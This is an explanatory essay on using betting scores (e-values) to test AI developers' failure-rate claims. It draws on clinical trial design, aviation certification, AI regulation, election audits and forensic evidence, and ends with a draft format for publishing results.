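| Stop if p is below | 0.000005 | 0.0013 | 0.0084 | 0.023 | 0.041 |

The first check will stop the trial only for an overwhelming result, and the last is almost as lenient as an ordinary test.

An *adaptive* design also lets researchers change the trial itself, for example by enrolling more patients or dropping a dose. ICH, an international body of drug regulators and companies, covers these designs in a draft guideline, *E20 Adaptive Designs for Clinical Trials* (2025). The draft requires the company to plan possible changes before the trial begins, and states that adjusting the number of patients midway can more than double the false alarm rate of an ordinary analysis. Eglovitch (2026) reports in *EU pharmaceutical groups suggest fixes to ICH E20 guideline* that drug companies have complained of having to do more to justify adaptive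 designs than standard ones.

Brannath and Fischer (2026) prove in *Anytime-valid testing with e-values and confirmatory adaptive designs* that these adaptive designs are formally equivalent to betting. Suppose a trial has a false alarm limit of 2.5%, and its plan allows the second stage a false alarm rate of 20% because the first-stage results were good. In betting terms, the researchers have turned $1 into 0.20/0.025, or $8. They then stake all $8 on the second stage, at odds that multiply it by five if the trial succeeds. They finish with either $40 or nothing.

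That last all-or-nothing bet is the main difference. It uses up the whole permitted error rate, which gives the trial the best chance of detecting a real effect. But researchers who narrowly miss have $0 to carry into a further trial, while a tester who bets more cautiously might finish with $15 and continue. Brannath and Fischer show that nobody can fully have both the best chance of detecting an effect and the ability to continue after a near miss.

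The flexibility of betting can make a trial much less likely to detect an effective treatment. Sokolova and Sokolov (2026), in *E-values for Adaptive Clinical Trials*, simulated a two-group trial with 20 checks and a false alarm limit of 2.5%. A group sequential design detected the effective treatment 86.1% of the time, against 72.3% for betting and 68.8% for a Bayesian rule adjusted to the same limit. Checking 20 times without correction raised the false alarm rate to between 13% and 15%. Betting did better than the group sequential design only when the researchers monitored the data continuously.

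AI testers would also have to allow for a larger sample, but they can do so more easily than people running clinical trials. Suppose a model fails on 3% of prompts instead of the promised 1%. An ordinary test with one check after 300 prompts, at p < 0.05, detects the higher rate about 80% of the time. A tester who bets that the rate is 3%, and stops once she has $20, detects it within 300 prompts only 71% of the time. If she may use up to 385 prompts, she matches the 80%, and because she often stops early, she uses about 210 on average. Running the extra 85 prompts usually costs little, whereas a clinical trial might need a year to find that many more patients.

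Better bets can reduce the loss. *Adaptive clinical trials based on design-optimal e-values with automatic curtailment* (2026) studies early cancer trials in which every patient gets the same drug and either responds or doesn't, which is mathematically the same as a run of pass-or-fail prompts. It designs bets for a limited number of patients, to maximise the chance of detecting an effect or minimise the expected trial size. It finds these bets a viable alternative to the best current designs.

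ICH raises two further problems that AI regulators would face. First, trials that stop early for success tend to exaggerate the effect. A tester who stops at $20 could do so after 3 failures in 14 prompts and report a failure rate of 21% for a model whose true rate is 3%. A regulator that needs to know the rate should require a minimum number of prompts, as drug regulators require enough patients to assess safety.

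The second is that people behave differently when they know the interim results. ICH therefore wants an independent committee, rather than the company, to see them. A public running total would let the developer see a critic's winnings grow and add a filter halfway through the test. The tester should keep the total confidential until she finishes, or the developer should have to freeze the model.

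### Aviation: a target that nobody tests directly

American and European authorities require that a failure which could destroy an airliner be "extremely improbable". In their guidance, this means about one occurrence per billion flight hours for each such type of failure. Demonstrating this rate by testing one machine would take hundreds of thousands of years.

Engineers instead calculate the probability from the failure rates of individual components. Suppose two independent control channels each fail once in 100,000 hours, and the aircraft is lost only if both fail in the same hour. The probability of losing it is then one in ten billion per hour, well within the limit. But if one in every thousand failures disables both channels, perhaps because they share a power supply, the probability is more than ten times the limit. Certification therefore depends heavily on arguments that failures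 are independent, and the rules also forbid designs in which any single failure could be catastrophic.

The main industry standard for aviation software, DO-178C, does not rely on estimated failure rates, because the committee that wrote it found no method of estimating them that deserved confidence. Instead, it lists objectives for the development process, such as tracing every requirement to code and tests, with 71 objectives for the most critical software. A betting score could support a claim about the failure rate of one part of an aircraft system, but it couldn't replace the argument that connects the parts. An AI regulator that copied the aviation target would need a similar argument.

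### AI laws require evaluations without saying how strong they must be

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to evaluate them using "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art", including adversarial testing. The Act presumes that any general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations is in this category. These duties have applied since 2 August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them with fines since 2 August 2026. Developers have until 2 August 2027 to comply for models that were already on the market when the duties began.

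Developers can show compliance by following a voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025. Its safety chapter calls for them to define levels of risk, decide which are acceptable, and evaluate their models rigorously enough for the results to be valid and reproducible. It also calls for independent outside evaluators, with some exceptions. The chapter sets no false alarm rate, minimum sample or maximum failure rate.

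Since 1 January 2026, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act has required large developers to publish a framework that explains how they assess catastrophic risks and which thresholds they use. When they release a new frontier model, they must also summarise the results of those assessments and report how involved outside evaluators were. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect on 1 January 2027, takes a similar approach, and neither law sets a statistical standard.

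| Rules | Numerical limit | What supports a decision |
|---|---|---|
| US medicines | Usually a 2.5% false alarm rate, by convention | One or more trials, plus other evidence |
| Airliners | About one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours, in guidance | Engineering analysis, tests of parts, control of the development process |
| EU rules for general-purpose AI | None | State-of-the-art evaluations |
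| California and New York laws on frontier AI | None | The developer's own framework and published assessments |

California also forbids developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. A betting score could be evidence that a precise claim was false. But the law doesn't require precise claims, so a cautious developer might promise only "robust safeguards", which is too vague to disprove by testing.

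Outside experts have proposed much stronger auditing, though they focus more on access and independence than on statistics. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines four levels of assurance, ranging from one where auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them to one where they could rule out significant deception by the company. Brundage and colleagues recommend the first level for frontier developers generally and the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced. They consider the top two infeasible for now.

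An assurance level and a betting score measure different things. An auditor could turn $1 into $1,000 while knowing only what the developer chose to show her, so a report should give both. Brundage and colleagues also want findings to lapse automatically when the assumptions behind them no longer hold, for instance after a change to the model, so a score of $1,000 for last month's version would no longer count.

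### Election officials already use these bets

The best precedent for using a betting method in public administration is the *risk-limiting audit* in American elections. Officials check a random sample of paper ballots until they have strong evidence that the reported winner really won. If they never get it, they count every ballot by hand, and the hand count decides the result.

In 2020 Philip Stark, a statistician at the University of California, Berkeley, set out SHANGRLA, a general method for auditing elections that turns a result into statements about averages. With two candidates, each ballot for the reported winner counts as 1, each for the loser as 0 and each blank ballot as ½. The reported winner won if the average is above ½, so the auditor bets against the claim that it is ½ or less.

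If the reported result is 55% to 45%, an auditor who bets on it gains 10% for each ballot for the winner and loses 10% for each ballot for the loser. She will typically reach $20 after about 600 ballots. If the reported result is 51% to 49%, she needs about 15,000 ballots.

A method that compares each sampled ballot with the machine's own record of it is far quicker. If the machines gave a 10-point lead to the wrong candidate by swapping votes, they must have misread at least 5% of the ballots, and 59 matching ballots in a row would be enough evidence against that. For a 2-point lead, they must have misread at least 1%, and the auditor needs 299 matching ballots. The arithmetic is the same for the claim "fails on at least 1% of prompts", so it also takes 299 clean prompts to reach $20 against that claim.

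Stark's later method, ALPHA, changes the bet as the audit proceeds. Suppose the reported winner got 52% of the votes, but the machines reported 60%. An auditor who kept betting on 60% would lose about 1.2% of her money per ballot, even though the right candidate won. With ALPHA, she uses the ballots she has already seen to move her bet closer to 52%.

An election with several candidates needs one bet for each rival to the reported winner. Panda compares AI agents the same way and points out that this method needs no correction for the number of rivals. If the reported winner is wrong, at least one bet is against a true claim, and the auditor can approve the result only if that bet succeeds by luck.

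The same reasoning would help a developer that promises safety in ten categories. For each category, the tester bets against the claim that the model fails on at least 1% of prompts, and the model passes only if all ten bets reach $20. If the model does fail that often in any category, it has at most a 1 in 20 chance of passing. That limit doesn't apply to a critic who announces whichever of ten bets succeeds.

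Colorado held the first statewide risk-limiting audits in 2017, and Rhode Island and Virginia also require them by law. Colorado's statute defines the audit by what it must achieve, which is to keep the risk of certifying a wrong outcome to an acceptable level. Officials can therefore adopt a better statistical method without legislators having to understand it.

Officials typically announce that the audit confirmed the result, often with the number of ballots checked and the discrepancies found. They don't tell voters that an auditor turned $1 into $20. The public can also watch some of the process. In Colorado, counties commit to their records of the votes before officials roll ten-sided dice in public to determine which ballots to check, so nobody can adjust the records to suit the sample.

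Even this simpler message is easy to misquote. A risk limit of 5% means that if the reported winner is wrong, the audit has at most a 5% chance of missing the error. It does not mean that the result is 95% likely to be right.

AI regulators can use dice to choose a random sample, as election auditors do, but they have no equivalent of a full hand count. An election has a fixed number of ballots, so officials can always count them all to find out who won. Nobody can run every prompt that users will ever type, so regulators have to state in the rule what happens when a test remains inconclusive.

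### Forensic science: support from experts, resistance in court

Forensic scientists have tried to give officials the likelihood ratio itself. Morrison and colleagues list the organisations that recommend likelihood ratios for evaluating evidence, including the Royal Statistical Society, the American Statistical Association, a network of European forensic institutes and the Forensic Science Regulator for England and Wales. They endorsed this method because they consider it logically correct, although experiments suggest that jurors often misread likelihood ratios.

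Morrison and colleagues cite texts, including the international standard ISO 21043-4:2025 on interpreting forensic evidence, that recommend expressing the ratio in words, either alongside the number or instead of it. Using words is especially common when the expert estimates the ratio from experience. Such estimates can be poor. In one study, handwriting examiners' estimates of how often particular features occur were off by an average of 20 percentage points.

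An English court objected to this kind of number in *R v T* (2010). A footwear examiner had compared a mark at a murder scene with the defendant's Nike trainers. He multiplied factors of 5 for the sole pattern, 10 for the size and 2 for the wear to get a likelihood ratio of 100. His report described the result as "moderate" scientific support and left out the calculation. The Court of Appeal quashed the conviction. It thought the figures for how common such shoes were did not justify using a formula, and it criticised the lack of transparency. It did not object to such calculations for DNA, where the data are much better.

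Morrison and colleagues call the ruling an infamous example of judges misunderstanding likelihood ratios. The court's reasoning has a serious weakness, because "moderate support" depends on the same doubtful figures whether or not the expert shows them. But the court was right to want to see the calculation and to ask where the numbers came from. The numbers behind a betting score from random prompts would be easier to trace, because the tester counts the failures herself and the odds come from the claim. She could still fail to show the calculation if she announced "$1 became $52" without disclosing that she had bet on 3%.

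### What a rule would have to settle

A regulator can't simply order developers to "report a betting score", because a friendly tester could then choose an easy claim or a timid bet. A workable rule needs at least five decisions:

- **The claim.** The rule has to define a failure, the group of prompts, the version and settings of the model, and the grader. It also needs a maximum failure rate, which could be 1% for rudeness but would have to be far lower for help with weapons.
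- **The bettor.** Somebody independent should place the bet. Brundage and colleagues propose disclosure of financial ties, waiting periods for people who move between developers and auditors, and terms that stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor. They also suggest a body to oversee the auditors.
- **The threshold.** A regulator that tests 1,000 honest developers should expect up to 50 of them to face a score of $20 by chance, but at most 2 or 3 to face $400.
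- **The registration.** The tester should file her bet before the developer freezes the model and a public random draw selects the prompts. Every test she starts has to count, including those she abandons.
- **The consequence.** The rule should state what happens at each score and what happens if the test ends without a clear result. The second decision settles who bears the burden of proof.

The regulator should probably also set a single failure rate to bet on, so that results from different studies are easier to combine. *Judith ter Schure's contribution to the Discussion of 'Testing by betting'* acknowledges that combining results becomes harder if every study chooses its own smallest effect of interest.

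A more serious consequence should require a higher score. Suppose the developer must pay for more testing if the score reaches $20 and withdraw its claim if it reaches $400. The tester carries her winnings into the second stage, so the first-stage results still count. If the model fails on 3% of prompts instead of 1%, she will typically reach $400 after about 455 prompts. A developer whose claim is true has at most a 1 in 20 chance of having to pay for more testing and at most a 1 in 400 chance of having to withdraw the claim.

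### Why regulators might keep what they have

The best reason to keep familiar standards is that people know how to use them. Drug regulators employ statisticians who have reviewed thousands of p-values and can spot a suspicious analysis. Companies have mature software for planning interim checks. Sokolova and Sokolov acknowledge that regulators have little familiarity with betting scores, and they recommend group sequential methods as the default for trials with standard outcomes and a fixed schedule. Betting scores also have a lower chance of detecting a real effect, which matters in medicine because a failed trial can keep a good drug from patients.

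Regulators can use a bet without abandoning their standards. Sokolova and Sokolov suggest keeping a betting record alongside the usual analysis, where it would control false alarms even if the schedule changed. Reviewers who prefer p-values can convert the highest wealth the bet reached into a p-value.

American courts haven't made 5% significance a legal boundary, so case law is a weaker reason to insist on it than it may seem. In *Matrixx Initiatives v. Siracusano* (2011), the Supreme Court unanimously held that reports of a drug's side effects can matter to investors even if they aren't statistically significant. The FDA's threshold is also a convention, which the agency can relax or tighten.

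AI regulators have even less to give up, because their laws contain no statistical convention and their reviewers have no decades of practice with one. Developers also change their models too often for anyone to know in advance how many tests a regulator will need, which is where betting has the clearest advantage over a fixed schedule of checks. But the first developer to lose a case because of a betting score will surely appeal, and the judge will probably never have seen one. Legislators would give the regulator a better chance on appeal if they wrote the acceptable risk of error into the law and left the bet to the technical rules, as Colorado did for elections.

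## What should a published report say, and would another measure do better?

A regulator that accepts betting scores still has to decide what testers should publish. The tester who saw 9 failures in 300 prompts could replace the $52 with a range for the failure rate, a probability that the developer is wrong, or a comparison with tossing coins. All of these come from the same count, so the choice depends on how her readers want to use the result.

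| Measure | Result for 9 failures in 300 | What a reader can do with it | What else the reader needs to know |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% interval | Failure rate between 1.4% and 5.6% | Compare the model with any limit | Whether the tester fixed the number of prompts in advance |
| Bayes factor | 14 | Update her own odds | Which rival rates the tester considered, and with what weights |
| Posterior probability | 93% that the promise is false | Use it directly in a decision | The tester's starting probability |
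| Surprise value | 8 bits, like 8 heads in a row | Judge how odd the result is | The assumptions behind the test |
| Betting score | $52 | Update her own odds, or pay for more prompts | What the bet was and when the tester registered it |

### The size of the problem

Only the interval shows how large the problem is. The p-values for 770 failures in 70,000 prompts and 9 in 300 are about the same, and the best possible bets would have made similar amounts, $31 and $52. The intervals are 1.0% to 1.2% and 1.4% to 5.6%, which show that the first model barely missed the promised failure rate and the second may have missed it badly. A reader can also apply a different limit, such as 2%. The 300 prompts don't settle whether the second model meets that limit, because 2% lies inside its interval.

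When Shafer presented his paper, someone in the live chat suggested replacing tests with intervals. Shafer objected that intervals need a model with an unknown quantity to estimate, so they don't help in testing, say, a weather forecaster's daily predictions. He also objected that readers always ask whether the interval contains zero, which brings back the p-value and its abuses. The first objection hardly matters here, because a failure rate is such a quantity. On the second, he is right about readers, who will all check whether the interval includes the promised 1%. If the tester could have kept adding prompts until the interval excluded 1%, readers should look instead at the betting interval, which runs from 1.2% to 6.1%.

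### Bayes factors and posterior probabilities

A Bayes factor is a likelihood ratio for hypotheses that allow many failure rates. The analyst gives each rate a weight, called a prior, and uses those weights to average the probability of the data across the rates. Suppose the tester compares a rate of exactly 1% with a rate somewhere between 1% and 10%, all equally plausible. The Bayes factor is 14. If she lowers the upper limit to 5%, it is 30, and if she raises the limit to 100%, it is 1.3.

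These three Bayes factors are also betting scores, since each is what she would have made by spreading her dollar over the rates in question. The two measures can differ when the claim allows more than one rate. The developer promised *at most* 1%, so a Bayesian might also spread weight evenly over all the rates from 0% to 1%. The Bayes factor against the promise then rises from 14 to 106, because rates far below 1% fit nine failures very badly and lower the average for the developer's side. But 106 isn't a betting score, because if the true rate were exactly 1%, which keeps the promise, this bet would pay about $15 on average for each dollar, mostly through enormous and very unlikely wins.

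Most readers want a posterior probability, which also requires choosing a prior. With the Bayes factor of 14, someone who started out thinking the promise 50% likely to be false should end at 93%. Someone who started at 10% should end at 61%, and someone who started at 1% should end at 13%. A tester could print all three results so that readers can use the one whose starting probability is closest to their own.

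A report shouldn't present a probability about the failure rate as neutral, because it depends on what the analyst assumed before seeing the data. An analyst who treats every failure rate from 0% to 100% as equally likely starts out 99% sure that the rate is above 1%, since 99% of the range lies above 1%. If she then reports a 99.9% probability after seeing the data, the result sounds more damning than the data alone justify.

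### Eight heads in a row

Greenland (2021), in *There are natural scores*, recommends presenting a p-value as a *surprise value*, or S-value, which is −log₂(p), measured in bits. The S-value for the 300 prompts is about 8.1. If the developer's claim is true, a result at least this bad is about as surprising as a fair coin landing heads eight times in a row, which happens about 4 times in 1,000. A p-value of 0.05 corresponds to only about four heads in a row, which most people have probably seen.

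This explains a p-value well, and anyone with a coin can check it. But Greenland reports no experiment on how readers understand it, and it still has the p-value's other faults.

Greenland's more important point is that the surprise counts against the developer's claim and the tester's background assumptions together. In calculating it, the tester assumed that she drew the prompts at random, that the answers were independent, and that the grader was right. A large value means that the claim or at least one of these assumptions is wrong, but the number alone doesn't show which. Greenland wants to know what a betting score means when such assumptions are in doubt.

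Shafer replies that this is mainly a problem about how people make predictions, and that soundly beating a prediction discredits it, however confident its author was in the assumptions. That is true, but it doesn't help a regulator decide whether to penalise the developer or replace the grader. A report should therefore list the assumptions and show which ones somebody checked.

### Turning a p-value into a bet

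Many published tests will give only a p-value. Shafer's rule, 1/√p − 1, converts the p-value from the 300 prompts into about $16, which is far below 1/p.

Vovk and Wang (2019), in *E-values*, call such a rule a *calibrator* and show that the payoffs of the best ones average exactly $1, the full stake, over p-values from 0 to 1.

A rule that paid $278, the full 1/p, for p = 0.0036 and every smaller p-value would use up the $1 stake and leave nothing for larger p-values. A tester who wants to be paid whatever p turns out to be must spread the stake across the whole range, and so gets less than 1/p at each value.

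The table compares Shafer's rule with others.

| Rule | Payoff at p = 0.0036 | Valid betting score? |
|---|---|---|
| −ln p | $5.60 | Yes |
| 1/(2√p) | $8.30 | Yes |
| 1/√p − 1 | $15.70 | Yes |
| κp^(κ−1), with the best κ chosen after seeing p | $18.20 | No |
| 1/p | $278 | No |

The rule 1/(2√p) belongs to the family κp^(κ−1), where κ (kappa) is a number between 0 and 1 that the tester must fix beforehand. Vovk and Wang warn that the $18.20 is an over-optimistic upper limit for this family that nobody could have won.

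Direct bets usually do better when the tester has a sensible rival in mind. Backing 3% made $52, and splitting the dollar among four rates made $23. But the tester who backed 10% was left with a tenth of a cent. A colleague who converted the p-value would have had $15.70 without choosing a rate. Converting the p-value is a reasonable fallback for someone with no idea which rate to back.

### Is the choice of rule arbitrary?

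Shafer thinks the choice of how to convert a p-value into a betting score is arbitrary. Greenland calls this "quite wrong", because a study's purpose can justify a choice. Statisticians have long used the logarithm of p to measure information, and −ln p averages exactly 1 when the claim being tested is true. Greenland therefore regards −ln p as the "natural" betting score.

Shafer concedes in his reply that other formulas suit other purposes, but his purpose is to test claims and combine the tests. The surprise value in bits doesn't qualify as a betting score, because its average is about 1.44 rather than 1. The natural logarithm qualifies, but its results are odd given what statisticians already believe about strength of evidence. A score of 10 corresponds to p = 0.008 under Shafer's rule, p = 0.01 under a rule of thumb from Harold Jeffreys, and p = 0.00005 under Greenland's natural-log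 rule.

Shafer has the stronger argument about betting. Greenland's logarithm, −ln p, is a sensible measure of information, but as a bet it pays very little even when the evidence is strong. To turn $1 into $100 with it, a tester would need a p-value of about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴, or 144 heads in a row. Shafer's own formula isn't special, though, and he says he likes it because it is easy to remember. Vovk mentions another rule of thumb, from the statistician I. J. Good, which gives only a range. For the 300 prompts, that range is about $9 to $83, which includes both the converted score and the $52.

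### Twenty-one criteria

Chugg and colleagues compare the measures more systematically. They collected 21 properties that statisticians of different schools want from a measure of evidence, then marked each measure on each property. Because a tester can bet in many ways, they gave betting scores two columns, one for what every betting score achieves and one for what at least one achieves. Counting their marks gives this:

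| Measure | Fully met | Partly met | Not met |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every betting score | 12 | 3 | 6 |
| At least one betting score | 19 | 2 | 0 |
| P-value | 8 | 1 | 12 |
| Bayes factor with a personal prior | 14 | 2 | 5 |
| Likelihood ratio between two exact hypotheses | 16 | 0 | 5 |

No single bet achieves everything in the second row. Chugg and colleagues warn against treating the list as a scorecard, because the properties differ in importance and some schools reject properties that others insist on.

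Every betting score limits false alarms, means the same thing for small and large samples, and works for broad claims such as "the average harm is at most 5%". Scores can also be combined when nobody knows how the tests depend on one another. Unlike p-values, they can also be combined when the result of one study led to the next.

The three properties that betting scores only partly meet all concern the analyst's choices. Two testers with the same data can report different scores. A bet with a fixed cut-off, such as "harm score below 1", changes if the grader switches from a 0–1 scale to a 0–100 scale. And spreading a dollar evenly over failure rates is a different bet from spreading it evenly over the odds of failure, though both sound neutral.

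The six failures are more serious, and the 300-prompt test can illustrate several of them.

- **Consistency.** With enough data, a good measure should side with the truth. A tester who always backs 3% will lose money in the long run against a model that fails on 1.5% of prompts, although the promise of 1% is false. She makes money only if the true rate is above about 1.8%.
- **Coherence.** Evidence against a weak promise should never exceed evidence against a stronger one that implies it. But if one tester backs 10% against "at most 1%" and another backs 3% against "at most 2%", the nine failures leave them with $0.0009 and $1.94.
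- **Dynamic consistency.** Analysing the data in pieces should give the same answer as analysing them together. A tester who splits her dollar among four rates and leaves it there for 300 prompts makes $23. If she divides her winnings equally among the four rates again after the first 100 prompts, with 3 failures before that point and 6 after it, she makes $16. Both results are valid.
- **Optional stopping within a test.** This failure looks strange, since safe stopping is the method's best-known advantage. It applies to a score that somebody designed for a fixed batch of 300, which has no defined value at prompt 150. A running record of wealth passes.

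The other two failures concern the *likelihood principle*, which holds that evidence depends only on how probable the observed data are under each hypothesis. Chugg and colleagues retell a well-known story in which an engineer measures some voltages with a meter that stops at 10, and every reading is below 10. A statistician says that the limit makes his p-value invalid. He withdraws the objection when the engineer says she would have used a better meter for high readings. Then she discovers that the better meter was broken that day, and he wants a new analysis. A simple likelihood ratio is the same in every version of the story. Betting scores in general aren't guaranteed to be, and whether a broader class of running bets could pass this test is an open question.

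The $52 does better than the "every betting score" row suggests, because it is both a likelihood ratio between two exact rates and a running record of wealth. It still fails on consistency, as the model with a 1.5% failure rate shows.

Chugg and colleagues discuss two general limitations. One is the tester's freedom to choose her bet. The other concerns the likelihood principle, which Allan Birnbaum derived in 1962 from two assumptions that many statisticians find harmless. P-values violate this principle. Betting scores are closely related to likelihood ratios but still don't follow it strictly, so its firmest supporters will remain dissatisfied.

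They conclude that, among measures able to handle broad claims, betting scores as a class meet the most criteria. Their table doesn't quite support this, because Bayes factors with personal priors get 14 full marks and betting scores get 12. The conclusion holds only if one discounts six of the Bayes factors' marks, which are for properties where Bayes factors have a clear meaning but generally don't limit false alarms. A regulator would have a fair reason to discount those marks.

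A larger gap matters more here. None of the 21 criteria is about whether a reader understands the number.

### Is 52 a lot?

A reader who sees "$1 became $52" will want to know whether that is strong evidence. The published scales disagree badly.

| Scale | Label for 52 | Where the top category begins |
|---|---|---|
| Shafer's suggestion for betting scores | Merits attention, not yet conclusive | 100 or 1,000 |
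| Jeffreys's scale for Bayes factors | Very strong | 100 |
| European forensic scale | Moderate | 1 million |
| US forensic DNA scale | Limited | 1 million |

The last row comes from SWGDAM (2025), a working group of forensic DNA specialists that advises the FBI. It labels ratios from 2 to just under 100 "limited", and "strong" begins at 10,000. Its scale differs from the others largely because DNA laboratories routinely report ratios in the billions and may compare a sample with a great many people. In one SWGDAM example, the highest ratio among 100 people who had *not* left the DNA was 0.002. Among 10,000 such people it was 85, and among a million it was 270,000. A ratio of 85 therefore means little if the sample has been compared with 10,000 innocent people. Likewise, a regulator who tests a handful of models can take a result of $52 more seriously than one who screens thousands.

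Even the correspondence between scores and p-values depends on the test. Jeffreys's rule of thumb equates p = 0.05 with a score of about 3.2 and p = 0.01 with a score of 10, but *Improved thresholds for e-values* (2024) calls such matching potentially arbitrary, because it depends on how the score varies when the claim is true. For one class of bets, a score of about 10, rather than the usual 20, is enough to keep false alarms at 5%. In the 300-prompt test, a tester who looks only once, at the end, needs 7 failures to reach $5. If the true failure rate is 1%, that happens about 3% of the time, far less often than the 20% that the general limit allows.

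The forensic rules on wording are more useful than the labels themselves. SWGDAM tells laboratories never to give a label without the ratio, and to print the whole scale if they use labels. It opposes an "inconclusive zone" for ratios near 1, because readers would assume that any ratio outside it was conclusive. When several analyses of the same data give different ratios, laboratories should report them all or, generally, the lowest.

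The Forensic Science Regulator's *Forensic science activities* (2026), which applies in England and Wales, also says a calculated number is preferable to words. It calls for two significant figures for ratios of 10 or more if the data are good. If the data are limited, it calls for only an order of magnitude, such as "between ten and one hundred times", and a verbal label. The University of Dundee's *Communicating uncertainty* expresses one result about textile fibres in three ways, as "50 times more support", as 10 to 100 times more, and as "moderate support".

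### A draft report

The draft below uses this evidence to illustrate the format. Everything in it is invented except the 9 failures, the 300 prompts and the calculations. Nobody has tested the format on readers.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim under test | The model fails on at most 1% of prompts of the stated kind (developer's announcement, 2 March). |
| Cases | 300 prompts. A public draw on 16 March selected them from 40,000 that an outside laboratory had collected from real users. The developer froze the model on 12 March. |
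| Result | The grader marked 9 answers as failures, or 3.0%. 95% interval for the failure rate: 1.2% to 6.1%, valid whenever the test stopped. |
| Bet | That the failure rate is 3%. The tester filed it with the regulator on 9 March. Implied target: $52. |
| Final wealth | $1 became $52. If the claim is true, the chance of ever reaching $52 is at most 1 in 52. |
| All other bets on this model | One, on a different kind of prompt: 1 failure in 100, and $1 became $0.40. |
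| Checks | Two experts reread the 9 answers and disagreed with the grader about one. With 8 failures, the final wealth would have been $17. |
| What the $52 is not | It is not the odds that the claim is false. It does not measure how harmful the failures were, or how the model behaves on other prompts. |

The count and the interval come before the money because they are useful even to a reader who ignores the bet. The entry states that the grader *marked* 9 answers as failures, following the Forensic Science Regulator's distinction between "I found none of the material" and "None of the material was present". The row of checks, included because of Greenland's objection, shows how much depends on one disputed answer. The entry has no verbal label because the published scales disagree badly.

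If the report also lists the other bet, a sceptical reader can correct the result herself. The average of the two scores, about $26, measures the evidence that at least one of the two promises is false.

The last row adapts the Forensic Science Regulator's standard warning to courts that strong support for one account doesn't by itself make that account the more likely one. Such warnings may not achieve much, since an explanation helped little in the experiment with video testimony, but leaving them out would be worse.

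A version for the public has room for much less:

> The developer promised that its model would fail on at most 1 prompt in 100, but in an outside test it failed on 9 of 300 prompts. The tester had bet $1 against the promise beforehand and finished with $52. This result counts against the promise, but it does not mean the odds are 52 to 1 that the promise is false.

If a newspaper cuts the second sentence, readers still have the promise and the count. The second sentence could instead leave out the bet: "A model that kept the promise would do this badly in about 4 of every 1,000 such tests." This version is shorter and needs no warning about odds, but readers could still mistake the figure for the chance that the developer is right. It is also accurate only if the tester decided on 300 prompts in advance. Showing each version to a few hundred people would be a cheap way to find out which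 one they can repeat correctly.
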